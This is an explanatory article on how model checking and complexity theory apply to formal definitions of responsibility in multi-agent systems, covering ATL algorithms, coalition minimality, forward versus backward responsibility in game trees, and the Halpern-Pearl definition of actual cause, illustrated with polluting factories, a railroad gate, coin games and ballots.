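# Model checking and computational complexity of responsibility properties

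## What is being checked and how its cost is measured

Model checking is the automatic verification that a finite model of a system has a given property. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have used it mostly to find out whether a program or circuit can end up in an error state. It can also be used to determine which agents are responsible when several of them together bring about a bad outcome. The agents may be people, companies, AI systems or the parts of a single machine. An algorithm applies a formal definition of "responsible" to the model, and computational complexity theory is used to measure how fast the algorithm's work grows as the model gets larger.

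Take two factories, A and B, on the same river. Each decides whether to pollute it, and the fish die only if both do. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, take the case from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and set it out as a table:

| | B pollutes | B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **A pollutes** | fish die | fish live |
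| **A does not pollute** | fish live | fish live |

The inputs to a checking task for this case are the model, the bad outcome (dead fish) and an agent or group of agents. Some definitions also need a record of what the factories actually did. The output can be a yes or no (is A responsible?), a number (how responsible is A?) or a set of agents (who is responsible?). These outputs can take very different amounts of computation. For definitions that yield a number, *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the problems of deciding whether the number is above zero, deciding whether it is above a given threshold, and computing it.

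### Models, coalitions and strategies

A transition system is a finite set of states, one of them the initial state, with arrows showing which state can follow which. A run is an infinite path along the arrows from the initial state. If a story ends, its last state has an arrow back to itself. If the factories decide in turn, they can be modelled this way with five states. A chooses in the first state, B chooses in one of the next two, depending on what A did, and the story ends in "fish dead" or "fish alive".

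An objective is the set of runs that count as good. A safety objective, written □¬F, contains the runs that never enter a given set F of bad states. A reachability objective, written ◇F, contains the runs that enter F, where F is usually a set of desired states. Keeping the fish alive is a safety objective whose only bad state is "fish dead". A run that violates the objective is a counterexample, and the only one in the factory example is the run in which A pollutes and then B pollutes.

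Researchers use a concurrent game structure to model agents who act at the same moment. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) defines it as a finite set of agents, a finite set of states labelled with the facts that hold in them, a list of the moves open to each agent in each state, and a transition table that gives the next state for every combination of moves. The factory example now needs only three states. At the start, each factory can pollute (move 1) or refrain (move 0). The combination (1,1) leads to "fish dead", and the other three lead to "fish alive". Unlike in the turn-based version, B cannot see A's choice before making its own.

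A coalition is a set of agents, possibly only one, that act together against everyone outside it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) merges the coalition in a turn-based game into a single player who controls all its members' states. A strategy is a rule that fixes an agent's move after every possible history, and a coalition's strategy is one such rule for each member. The outcomes of a strategy are all the runs that can still happen when the coalition follows it and the other agents do as they like. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬dead means that coalition A has a strategy whose outcomes all avoid dead fish forever. Checking an ATL formula only requires considering memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state. A finite model has only finitely many of these, which greatly reduces the search.

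The algorithm does not even have to try them one by one. It relies on what control theorists call controllable predecessors. For a coalition C and a set of states S, these are the states in which C has a move that leads into S whatever the others choose:

CPre(C, S) = { ℓ : C has a move m in ℓ with Next(ℓ, C, m) ⊆ S }

Here Next(ℓ, C, m) is the set of states that can follow ℓ once C has made the move m. To decide whether C can keep the system safe, the algorithm starts with the set of all states outside F. It removes every state that is not a controllable predecessor of the current set, and repeats this until the set stops changing. C has a safe strategy if and only if the initial state is in the final set.

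In the factory example, the algorithm begins with the start state and "fish alive". It keeps the start state because A's move 0 leads from there to "fish alive" whether B plays 0 or 1. It also keeps "fish alive", which leads only to itself. Factory A alone could therefore have saved the fish, and by symmetry so could B. Under counterfactual responsibility, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did, so both factories are responsible when both pollute. In general, the running time for an ATL formula is proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula.

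A single agent does not always have such power, so the definitions use coalitions. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) has a variant with three factories, in which 15 kilograms of pollutant are enough to kill the fish and factories A, B and C hold 20, 10 and 10 kilograms. If the factories decide at the same time, none of them can guarantee the fish's survival alone, because the other two would still have enough pollutant to kill the fish. But A and B together can guarantee it, as can A and C, because the remaining factory has only 10 kilograms.

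### Forward and backward responsibility

The same variant shows how forward and backward responsibility differ. Forward responsibility concerns all possible runs of a system, and an engineer can compute it before anything has gone wrong. Backward responsibility concerns one run that did go wrong. Suppose A held its pollutant back while B and C dumped theirs, and the fish died. In the forward sense, A is the most important of the three, because every coalition that can guarantee the fish's survival includes it. In the backward sense, with the others' actual choices held fixed, either B or C could have saved the fish by holding back, but A could have done nothing better than it did.

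*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) defines the two notions with the same formula but applies it to a different game for each, and the backward notion takes the counterexample as an additional input. To build the backward game, Baier and colleagues delete all transitions except the one the run took at every state on the observed run, unless the state belongs to the coalition under examination. They call this engraving the run into the model. Only the coalition can then depart from the observed run.

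The observed run does not show which choices would be made at states it never visited. In the pessimistic version, an opponent who wants the bad outcome controls these states, except those the coalition controls. In the optimistic version, the choices at all of them are made to achieve the good outcome. As a result, only states on the observed run can bear any responsibility in the optimistic version, and for some objectives responsibility is much easier to compute.

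### Model checking, satisfiability and checking a design

The verdict on the two factories came from model checking, in which an algorithm is given a model and decides whether a statement is true in it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any model makes a given formula true. The statement "the fish die, and neither factory could have prevented it" is false in the two-factory model, but it is satisfiable. It is true of a river where one factory's pollution is enough to kill the fish and both factories pollute, since neither could have prevented the deaths by not polluting. A satisfiability result can show whether a set of rules about responsibility is consistent, but it does not directly show who is responsible in a particular system. The computational complexity of satisfiability can also be quite different from that of model checking, because the algorithm must reason about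 all models instead of a fixed one.

Checking a design is closer to model checking because the model is again fixed, but the behaviour varies. A designer may want to know whether every run that ends badly has at least one responsible agent. This is true for the two factories, since the fish die under only one combination of moves and both factories are responsible under that combination. The design therefore has no responsibility gap, which is a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible. With more agents, there can be too many bad combinations to check one at a time, and a method that quickly determines responsibility for one of them may be of little help in checking them all.

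### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists measure how many steps it takes to solve a problem as a function of the length of its input. By convention they take the worst case, which is the largest number of steps the algorithm needs on any input of length n. The important distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. Sixty factories that each either pollute or refrain have 2⁶⁰ joint choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a sixty-digit binary number, which is always less than 2⁶⁰, can exceed the estimated age of the universe in seconds.

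A complexity class is the set of problems that algorithms can solve within a given limit. The definitions below follow the textbook chapter *Complexity Theory* (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012) where it covers them.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can decide the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time (in the mirror class coNP, every "no" has one). |
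| D^P | The answer is "yes" exactly when one NP condition and one coNP condition both hold. |
| Delta-2 | A polynomial-time algorithm can decide the problem if it may consult an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. |
| Sigma-k | The problem has the form "there is … such that for all … there is …", with k alternating blocks, "there is" first, and a polynomial-time test at the end. |
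| Pi-k | The problem has the same form with "for all" first. |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can decide the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
| #P | The task is to count the solutions of an NP problem. |
| EXP | An algorithm can decide the problem in exponential time. |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. |
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time. |

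Sigma-1 is NP and Pi-1 is coNP. The Sigma and Pi classes together make up the polynomial hierarchy, and they suit responsibility because its definitions contain "there is" and "for all". Jiang and Naumov write the factories' obligation as the formula γ(v_a, v_b) = ¬(v_a ∧ v_b), where each variable is 1 if the factory pollutes and 0 if it does not. Deciding whether the fish can die is an NP problem, since it means deciding whether some values of v_a and v_b make γ false. Deciding whether A can guarantee their survival involves two blocks of quantifiers, ∃v_a ∀v_b γ(v_a, v_b), which is the Sigma-2 pattern. In this example A can do so by setting v_a to 0. If each agent controls a hundred variables instead of one, no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

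One can read the blocks as moves in a game between a player who tries to make the formula true and one who tries to make it false. Each additional block adds another move to look ahead. If the number of blocks can grow with the input, deciding who wins is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Other classes in the table correspond to other features of a definition. D^P naturally fits a minimality condition, which requires that a given change would have averted the outcome and that no smaller change would have. #P applies when an agent's responsibility depends on how many coalitions it makes a difference to.

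P is contained in NP, NP in D^P, D^P in Delta-2, and Delta-2 in both Sigma-2 and Pi-2. These classes all lie within the polynomial hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE. PSPACE is contained in EXP, and EXP in NEXP. #P is not part of this ordering because its problems have numbers as answers, but a polynomial-time algorithm with a #P oracle can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

Input length depends on how one writes the model. The table for n factories has 2ⁿ cells, while a formula may be far shorter, so the same question can be in P for a model written out in full and much harder for a compact one.

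### Reductions, and the limits of a worst-case bound

Hardness proofs use reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then give a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class, which makes it one of the hardest problems in that class.

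Baier and colleagues reduce the forward problem to the backward one. Both problems ask whether a state ever makes the difference, meaning that some coalition of states fails to secure a reachability objective without it and succeeds with it. The forward problem was already known to be NP-hard. The reduction takes any forward instance and adds a new initial state with two arrows, one to the old initial state and one to a dead end from which the target cannot be reached. The observed run goes straight into the dead end. A coalition can then succeed only if it controls the new initial state, since engraving otherwise removes the arrow to the old model. If it does control that state, it faces the same game as before, because the observed run visits none of the old states. A state therefore makes a difference in the new backward problem exactly if it made one in the old forward problem, so the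 (pessimistic) backward problem is also NP-hard.

How much a hardness result rules out depends partly on unproven assumptions. Laroussinie and colleagues follow common practice in assuming that P differs from NP and that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, so its levels are distinct. EXP-complete problems lie outside P without any such assumption, because EXP provably contains problems that are not in P.

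A worst-case bound also doesn't reliably predict the running time on a particular model. It guarantees only that some inputs of each length take a long time, or that none do, and a particular model may be very different from those inputs. The number of states predicted very little about running time in tests by Baier and colleagues, who ran their tool on a laptop with a 60-second limit. A model with 999,002 states took 1.73 seconds, while one with 41 states, on the same kind of objective, did not finish. In the large model, a single state had all the responsibility, and the algorithm could rule out the rest in large blocks. In the small one, which they had designed as a stress test, 21 states had some responsibility. Without the block method, the tool also timed out on the large model.

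A problem in P may still take a long time to solve, since n⁹⁹ is a polynomial. According to Allender and colleagues, however, most natural problems in P have algorithms that run in time n⁴ or less.

### Why the definition comes first

What the algorithm has to look for depends on how responsibility is defined, and there are five main families of definitions. If responsibility is the power to prevent an outcome, the algorithm searches for a strategy, as it did for the factories above. If it is being part of an actual cause, the algorithm changes what an agent did, holds some other facts fixed, and tests whether the outcome disappears. If it is a share of the power to change the outcome, the algorithm finds or counts the coalitions in which an agent tips the balance. If it is seeing to it that something happens, the algorithm tests whether the agent's actual choice guaranteed the outcome. In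 the fifth family, which comes from computer security, parties are responsible if their departures from a protocol's rules were enough to cause a violation. When both factories pollute, both are responsible under the first two definitions, and each has a half share under the third. Under the fourth, neither factory alone saw to it that the fish died, but the pair did. Under the fifth, the answer depends on whether a rule forbade polluting.

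Even small differences between definitions in the same family can move a problem from one complexity class to another. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) compares three versions of one definition of actual cause. They agree on the simplest cases, but the newest has lower computational complexity than the two before it. Halpern does not think anyone can prove that one version is right, so he aims only to show that a definition is useful. If he is correct, complexity is a fair consideration in choosing a definition.

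## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

If a coalition could have prevented an outcome whatever the other agents did, the outcome came about only because the coalition let it. This is the main reason to call the coalition responsible. Its members cannot claim that they had no choice or that others would have brought the outcome about anyway, because they had a strategy that would have prevented it against anything the others could do. The definition covers omissions as well as actions. Conversely, it seems fair not to blame an agent that could not have changed anything. Philosophers call this idea the principle of alternative possibilities.

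Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, develop a minimal version of this view. If two political parties together hold a majority in parliament, they are responsible for the laws it passes, because they could have joined forces to block them. The parties' intentions do not matter and the outcome need not have occurred, so an algorithm needs only a model of what the agents can do.

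### Which coalitions are responsible

Bulling and Dastani use concurrent game structures and look one step ahead. Let q be the current state and S the set of states in which the bad outcome holds. A coalition C can prevent S if its members have a joint move at q that leads outside S whatever the other agents do. C is weakly responsible for S if it can prevent S and no proper subset of C can. C is responsible in the full sense if it can prevent S and every other coalition that can prevent S contains C. At most one coalition meets this stricter condition, and often none does.

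In one of Bulling and Dastani's examples, two drivers can each drive or wait, and they crash if both drive. A relative of the second driver can also prevent the crash, by poisoning that driver. Each of the three can prevent the crash alone, so each is weakly responsible, and no coalition is responsible in the full sense. It seems wrong to treat the relative the same as the drivers, but Bulling and Dastani reply that their notion has no moral connotation. A modeller who does not regard poisoning as a real option can delete it from the relative's moves, and the relative is then no longer responsible. The modeller therefore makes part of the moral judgement before any algorithm runs.

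If several coalitions are weakly responsible, some agents may belong to all of them. Bulling and Dastani call the set of these agents the most responsible coalition. In the river example with three factories, {A, B} and {A, C} are weakly responsible, so the most responsible coalition is {A}. In the drivers example, the most responsible coalition is empty.

Enforcing requires a single joint move that works against every choice the others might make. Bulling and Dastani also define a weaker power, avoiding, which requires only that for every choice by the others, the coalition has some move that leads outside S. For example, two players each pick a side of a coin without seeing the other's pick, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. Each player can avoid a mismatch, since one side always matches the other's pick, but can't enforce a match without knowing which side that is. Responsibility requires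 enforcing, so only the two players together are responsible.

Investigators can add evidence about what agents did by deleting every transition that conflicts with it. If a coalition had the power to prevent S in the original model but lacks it in the reduced one, the evidence counts against that coalition. Suppose inspectors saw factory B dump its 10 kilograms. A and B can then no longer guarantee the fish's survival, since C might dump another 10. A and C still can, by both holding back. The evidence therefore counts against {A, B} but not {A, C}. It shows only that {A, B} was careless, because the fish may still live.

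### Translating the definition into ATL

In coalition logic, a logic of what groups can achieve in one step, [C]φ means that C has a joint move that makes φ true in the next state. As Bulling, Dix and Jamroga explain in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, coalition logic is the part of ATL that concerns only the next state. The same statement in ATL is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X φ, where X stands for "next". C is weakly responsible for φ if and only if this formula is true:

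⟨⟨C⟩⟩ X ¬φ ∧ ⋀ { ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩ X ¬φ : D is a proper subset of C }

The first part is true when C can prevent φ, and the second when no smaller coalition inside C can. Bulling and Dastani write the second part with a quantifier over coalitions. In a finite system this quantifier adds no expressive power, but it can make formulas exponentially shorter, since a coalition with k members has 2ᵏ − 1 proper subsets. Bulling and Dastani leave open the complexity of checking their formulas.

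Many outcomes can happen at any time, not only in the next step. Replacing X with G ("always") covers them, as in the formula for the factories. If the bad outcome is that something good never happens, the right operator is F ("eventually").

### The algorithm on a small game

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the standard algorithm for checking ATL formulas. One of its examples is a game between a train and a gate controller at a railroad crossing, in which only one of the two players moves in each state.

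| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| q0: train outside, no request | train | stay outside (q0), request entry (q1) |
| q1: request pending | controller | grant it (q2), deny it (q0), delay (q1) |
| q2: permission granted | train | enter (q3), give up the permission (q0) |
| q3: train in the gate | controller | keep the gate closed (q3), reopen it (q0) |

Suppose first that the bad outcome is the train entering the gate. To check whether the controller could prevent it, the algorithm finds the states that satisfy ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G ¬in_gate. It uses the procedure from the factory example. In a turn-based game, a state where the coalition moves stays in the set if at least one of its arrows leads back into the set. A state where someone else moves stays only if all of its arrows do.

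1. The starting set is {q0, q1, q2}, which leaves out only the bad state q3.
2. The algorithm removes q2, because the train moves there and could enter the gate. It keeps q0, whose arrows lead to q0 and q1, and it keeps q1, where the controller can deny the request.
3. The set is now {q0, q1}. The train can only go to q0 or q1 from q0, and the controller can still deny the request in q1. Nothing more drops out, so the algorithm stops.

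Starting from q0 or q1, the controller can therefore keep the train out, but it cannot do so from q2, because it has given up that power by granting permission. The same procedure for the train ends with {q0, q1, q2}, since the train can always stay outside or give up its permission. For the empty coalition, the procedure removes q2, then q1, then q0, leaving no states. Someone therefore has to act to keep the train out. Either the train or the controller can do so alone from q0, but only the train can from q2.

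If the bad outcome is that the train never gets through the gate, the relevant formula is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F in_gate. The algorithm then works in the opposite direction, starting with the target state q3 and adding every controllable predecessor until the set stops growing. For the train alone, it adds q2, where the train can enter, and stops at {q2, q3} because the controller might deny the request in q1. For the controller alone, it adds nothing, because the train can give up its permission in q2. For the two together, it adds q2, q1 and q0 in turn. From q0, only the train and the controller acting together can ensure that the train gets through.

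Two equivalences explain why the procedure is correct:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ

A coalition can keep φ true forever exactly when φ is true now and the coalition can move to a state where it still has that power. It can eventually make φ true exactly when φ is true now or it can move to a state from which it can do so. The algorithm computes the largest set of states that satisfies the first equivalence and the smallest that satisfies the second. Both sets are fixed points, meaning that repeating the computation step leaves them unchanged.

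Formulas can also contain other formulas about power. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ((outside ∧ ¬granted) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G outside) means that whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it out forever. The algorithm first finds the states where the inner formula is true, q0 and q1, then treats that formula as an ordinary label on those states. The whole formula is true in this game.

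When agents move at the same time, Alur and colleagues first convert the model into a turn-based game between the coalition and everyone else. They add an intermediate state for each joint move the coalition can make. The coalition chooses one of these states, and its opponents then choose among the outcomes that the joint move allows. The number of states and arrows in the converted game is proportional to the number of transitions in the original, so simultaneous moves do not change how the running time grows. ATL model checking is P-complete, even for a single fixed formula on a turn-based game.

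A single controllable-predecessor test is enough for the one-step outcomes in Bulling and Dastani's definition. Laroussinie and colleagues show that constant-depth circuits can perform this test if the model lists every transition, so the test is much easier than the hardest problems in P.

Other kinds of outcome take longer to check. A richer logic, ATL*, can combine several conditions on a run, such as "the train makes infinitely many requests and the controller grants only finitely many". Alur and colleagues prove that model checking ATL* takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The doubly exponential growth is in the length of the formula, so for formulas of bounded length the problem is again in P.

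Assumptions about how agents behave can change who is responsible. If the controller must eventually grant permission when the train keeps asking, the train alone has the power to get through from q0, because it can ask again after every refusal. Without this assumption, it needs the controller's cooperation. Under such assumptions, called strong fairness constraints, ATL model checking becomes PSPACE-complete.

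### One coalition or all of them

A coalition never loses the power to prevent an outcome by gaining members, because its old members can keep using the same strategy. So if any proper subset of C can prevent the outcome, then so can one that lacks exactly one member of C. To test whether C is minimal, the algorithm can therefore check only the coalitions formed by removing a single member from C. This takes |C| further checks instead of one for each of the 2^|C| − 1 proper subsets.

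In the train game, the pair passes this test when the bad outcome is the train never getting through, because neither agent can prevent that alone. It fails when the bad outcome is the train entering the gate, because either agent can prevent that alone. The whole procedure takes polynomial time for a given coalition and a model that lists every transition.

Finding all the minimal coalitions can take far longer. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar give the example of a secret ballot between two candidates, A and B, with an odd number n of voters. A coalition can prevent A's defeat if and only if it has at least (n + 1)/2 members, so the minimal coalitions are those with exactly that many. There are 462 of them with 11 voters and about 2 × 10²⁹ with 101, so no algorithm can list them all quickly for large n.

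Some questions about the minimal coalitions can be answered without listing them all. To find one minimal coalition, an algorithm can start with all the agents and remove each in turn if the remaining agents could still prevent the outcome. To find the most responsible coalition, it can test for each agent whether all the others together could prevent the outcome. If they could not, that agent belongs to every minimal coalition. In the river example, B and C together cannot save the fish from A's 20 kilograms, so A belongs to both minimal coalitions.

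Deciding whether an agent belongs to at least one minimal coalition seems harder. The problem is in NP, since a minimal coalition that includes the agent is a short proof of a "yes" answer. Baier, Funke and Majumdar also use the minimal coalitions to compute each agent's share of responsibility.

### Three notions on a game tree

ATL formulas describe what coalitions could do from a given state, not what they did or knew on the way to a particular outcome. Baier, Funke and Majumdar use game trees to represent both. A game tree starts at a root and branches at every choice, so each state has exactly one history. A play is a path from the root to a leaf, and each leaf's label shows whether the bad event E occurred. Some choices belong to Nature, a player that moves at random. States that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must make the same choice in all of them.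 The game has perfect recall if no player forgets what it knew or did earlier.

The running example is a coin game for three players. Player 1 chooses between mode A and mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing heads or tails. The outcome E occurs if the two sides do not match.

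A coalition is forward responsible if it has a strategy from the root that guarantees that E does not occur, and no smaller coalition inside it has one. No single player is forward responsible in the coin game. Player 3 alone can prevent E in mode B, but cannot be sure of matching player 2 in mode A. Players 1 and 3 are forward responsible together, because player 1 can choose mode B and player 3 can then copy the coin. Players 2 and 3 are also forward responsible together, because they can both choose heads in mode A and player 3 can copy the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 are not, because player 3 can prevent a match in either mode.

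Strategic backward responsibility concerns one play that ended in E. A coalition satisfies the condition if, at some state on that play, it could have switched to a strategy guaranteed to avoid E. The strategy must work from every state in the same information set, so that the coalition could have known it would work. The coalition must also be minimal, as before. If the mismatch happened in mode A, the responsible coalitions are again {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If it happened in mode B, player 3 alone is responsible, because player 3 saw the coin and chose the other side.

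Causal backward responsibility drops the knowledge requirement. It takes all players' strategies as given, including what they would have done at states the play never reached. A coalition satisfies the condition if it could have avoided E by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs and Nature made the same choices as in the actual play. Again, only minimal coalitions count. In the simple two-player coin game from before, each player is causally responsible for a mismatch, since either could have prevented it by choosing the other side, but neither is strategically responsible, because neither could have known which side to choose.

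Causal responsibility depends on what the players would have done in situations that did not arise. Suppose player 1 chose mode B, the coin landed heads and player 3 chose tails, but players 2 and 3 would both have chosen heads in mode A. Player 3 is then causally responsible, and so is player 1, because choosing mode A would have led to a match. Suppose instead that player 1 chose mode A, player 2 chose heads and player 3 chose tails, but player 3 would have copied the coin in mode B. All three are then causally responsible, since each could have produced a match by changing only its own choice.

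| What happened | Notion | Responsible coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | forward | {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Mismatch in mode A | strategic backward | {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| Mismatch in mode B | strategic backward | {3} |
| Mismatch in mode B; 2 and 3 would have matched in mode A | causal backward | {1}, {3} |
| Mismatch in mode A; 3 would have copied the coin in mode B | causal backward | {1}, {2}, {3} |

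Baier, Funke and Majumdar also discuss a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. If the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet is the only one causally responsible. In the forward and strategic senses, the ten are responsible only as a group, because no smaller group could have been certain of saving the prisoner. Which answer is right depends on whether one wants to identify the person who made the difference or the people who could knowingly have prevented the death.

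Forward responsibility is the strongest of the three notions and causal responsibility is the weakest. A forward responsible coalition contains a strategically responsible one for every play that ends in E, and a strategically responsible coalition contains a causally responsible one. Changing one's own behaviour while the rest stays fixed is also a familiar test for causes. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two approaches by constructing a concurrent game structure from a causal model.

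### How forward and backward responsibility are linked

Baier, Funke and Majumdar's main theorem is that, in a game with perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible for E if and only if it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition for every play that ends in E, and no smaller coalition inside it does. In the coin game, {1, 3} meets this condition. The responsible coalition it contains is {1, 3} itself for mismatches in mode A and {3} for mismatches in mode B. Player 3 alone does not meet the condition, because {3} contains no responsible coalition for a mismatch in mode A.

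One direction of the proof is short. If a coalition can prevent E starting from the root, it has that power at the first state of every bad play.

For the other direction, suppose that on every bad play the coalition could at some point have guaranteed that E would not occur. On each bad play, mark the first information set where it could have done so. Each marked set has a plan that prevents E from there, and the coalition can combine these plans into one strategy as long as none can begin while another is under way. Perfect recall ensures this. If a play passed through two different marked sets, every play through the later set would also have passed through the earlier one, so the later set would never have been the first and would not have been marked. Since every path to E runs through a marked set, the combined strategy prevents E from the root.

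The proof assumes that members of a coalition share what they know. Without this assumption, player 2 might be able to tell two situations apart while player 3 could not, even though only player 3 could act on the difference. The pair could then prevent the outcome in either situation taken alone, but player 3 would not know which action to take. Baier, Funke and Majumdar avoid this problem by letting the merged coalition remember everything its members have seen and done.

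For an engineer, the theorem means that an analysis made in advance will agree with later investigations. If {1, 3} is forward responsible, then for any mismatch that occurs, some group within {1, 3} could knowingly have prevented it.

### Why the check takes polynomial time

Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given coalition is responsible in any of the three senses. They reduce each question to a two-player zero-sum game between the coalition and everyone else, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The coalition receives 1 if the play avoids E and −1 otherwise. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the coalition the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Algorithms from the 1990s can compute this value in time polynomial in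 the size of the tree, even if the players have hidden information.

For forward responsibility, the coalition can guarantee avoiding E if and only if the value is 1. In the coin game, the value for player 3 alone is 0, because the others can choose mode A and player 2 can pick a side at random. The value for players 1 and 3 together is 1.

For strategic backward responsibility, the algorithm builds a new game for each state on the observed play. In each game, an opponent first chooses any state in the same information set, and play continues from there as before. The coalition had the required power if at least one of these games has value 1.

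For causal backward responsibility, the algorithm deletes the branches that the other players' strategies never take, along with the choices by Nature that conflict with the observed play. It then computes the value of what remains.

Minimality again requires removing one member at a time. With n players, the algorithm runs the relevant procedure at most n + 1 times.

The bound is polynomial in the size of the tree, and trees can be very large. A secret ballot with 11 voters has 2,048 possible plays, and one with 101 voters has about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A tree also needs a separate copy of a state for each history that leads to it, whereas a transition system can reuse the state. The result therefore does not apply to concurrent game structures with hidden information, where checking responsibility takes more computation. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) study that setting in *Strategic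 Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*.

### When no single agent has the power

A common objection to this view is that one agent among many can rarely prevent an outcome. Suppose candidate A loses the ballot of 11 voters 4 to 7. No single voter could have ensured A's victory, or even changed the result. If responsibility required individual power, nobody would be responsible for A's defeat.

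Checking coalitions answers part of this objection. Any six voters could have ensured A's victory, so some coalitions are responsible even though no individual is. More generally, if a game has no random moves and an outcome was avoidable, then all the agents together could have prevented it, so some minimal coalition among them is responsible.

But it is less clear what follows for the individual voters, because each of them, including the four who voted for A, belongs to 252 of the 462 minimal coalitions. Strategic backward responsibility gives the same result, because the ballot is secret and nobody could know how the others would vote. Causal backward responsibility excludes the four who voted for A. Changing two votes for B would have changed the outcome, so the responsible coalitions are the 21 pairs of people who voted for B.

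The reply also assumes that members of a coalition could have agreed on a plan and shared what they knew. This is reasonable for two parties in parliament or several AI systems under one operator, but much less so for six strangers in a secret ballot, who may have had no way to find each other. The algorithms still count the strangers as a coalition unless the modeller builds limits on communication into the game.

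When outcomes depend on chance, even all the agents together may be unable to guarantee a good one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two autonomous vehicles approaching a junction in snow. They crash if neither stops. Even when braking, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so if both brake they still crash with probability 0.12. No coalition can rule out a crash, so none is forward responsible for one.

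Mu and Najib instead start from the strategies the vehicles followed. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a coalition whose strategies guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so with that agent's strategy left open. If neither vehicle brakes, their strategies together guarantee a crash, but a crash is no longer certain if either strategy is left open, so both vehicles are responsible. Mu and Najib also measure how much each vehicle's strategy raises the probability of a crash. They extend a probabilistic version of ATL with these degrees of responsibility and show that model checking the extended logic is in PSPACE.

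## Responsibility as being part of an actual cause

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If a candidate wins a ballot 11 to 0, every vote fails this test, yet it would be odd to say that none of them helped cause the victory. Definitions of actual cause handle such cases by applying the test to a changed situation. If five voters had switched sides, the candidate would have won 6 to 5, and each of the six remaining votes would have passed the test.

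The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of this kind in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables, and a setting u of these variables is called a context. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that gives its value as a function of the other variables. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, so a context determines all the values, and an algorithm can compute them one after another.

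In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The endogenous variables are the two amounts, A and B, and D, which is 1 if the fish die. If t kilograms are enough to kill the fish, then D = 1 when A + B ≥ t, and D = 0 otherwise.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y] φ means that in model M and context u, φ would be true if one set the variables Y to the values y and let the rest follow their equations. For t = 120, [A ← 0] D = 0 and [B ← 0] D = 0 are both true, so each company passes the but-for test. For t = 50, both are false, because either company's pollutant is enough on its own.

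### Three versions of the definition

In all three versions, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions, which Halpern labels AC1 to AC3. AC1 requires that X = x and φ are both true in the actual context. AC3 requires that no proper subset of X meets the other two conditions. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

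The versions differ only in AC2. In the original version, one splits the endogenous variables into a set Z, which includes X, and a set W. There must be a split, new values x′ for X and values w for W such that:

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values

Part (a) applies the but-for test in a contingency, a changed situation in which W has the values w. Part (b) ensures that the contingency alone does not prevent φ. As long as X keeps its actual value, φ must remain true, even if some of the variables in Z are reset to their actual values. In the river example with t = 50, let W be {B} and set B to 0. The fish then die if A dumps 100 kilograms and live if it dumps nothing, so A's dumping is a cause. B's dumping is also a cause by the same argument.

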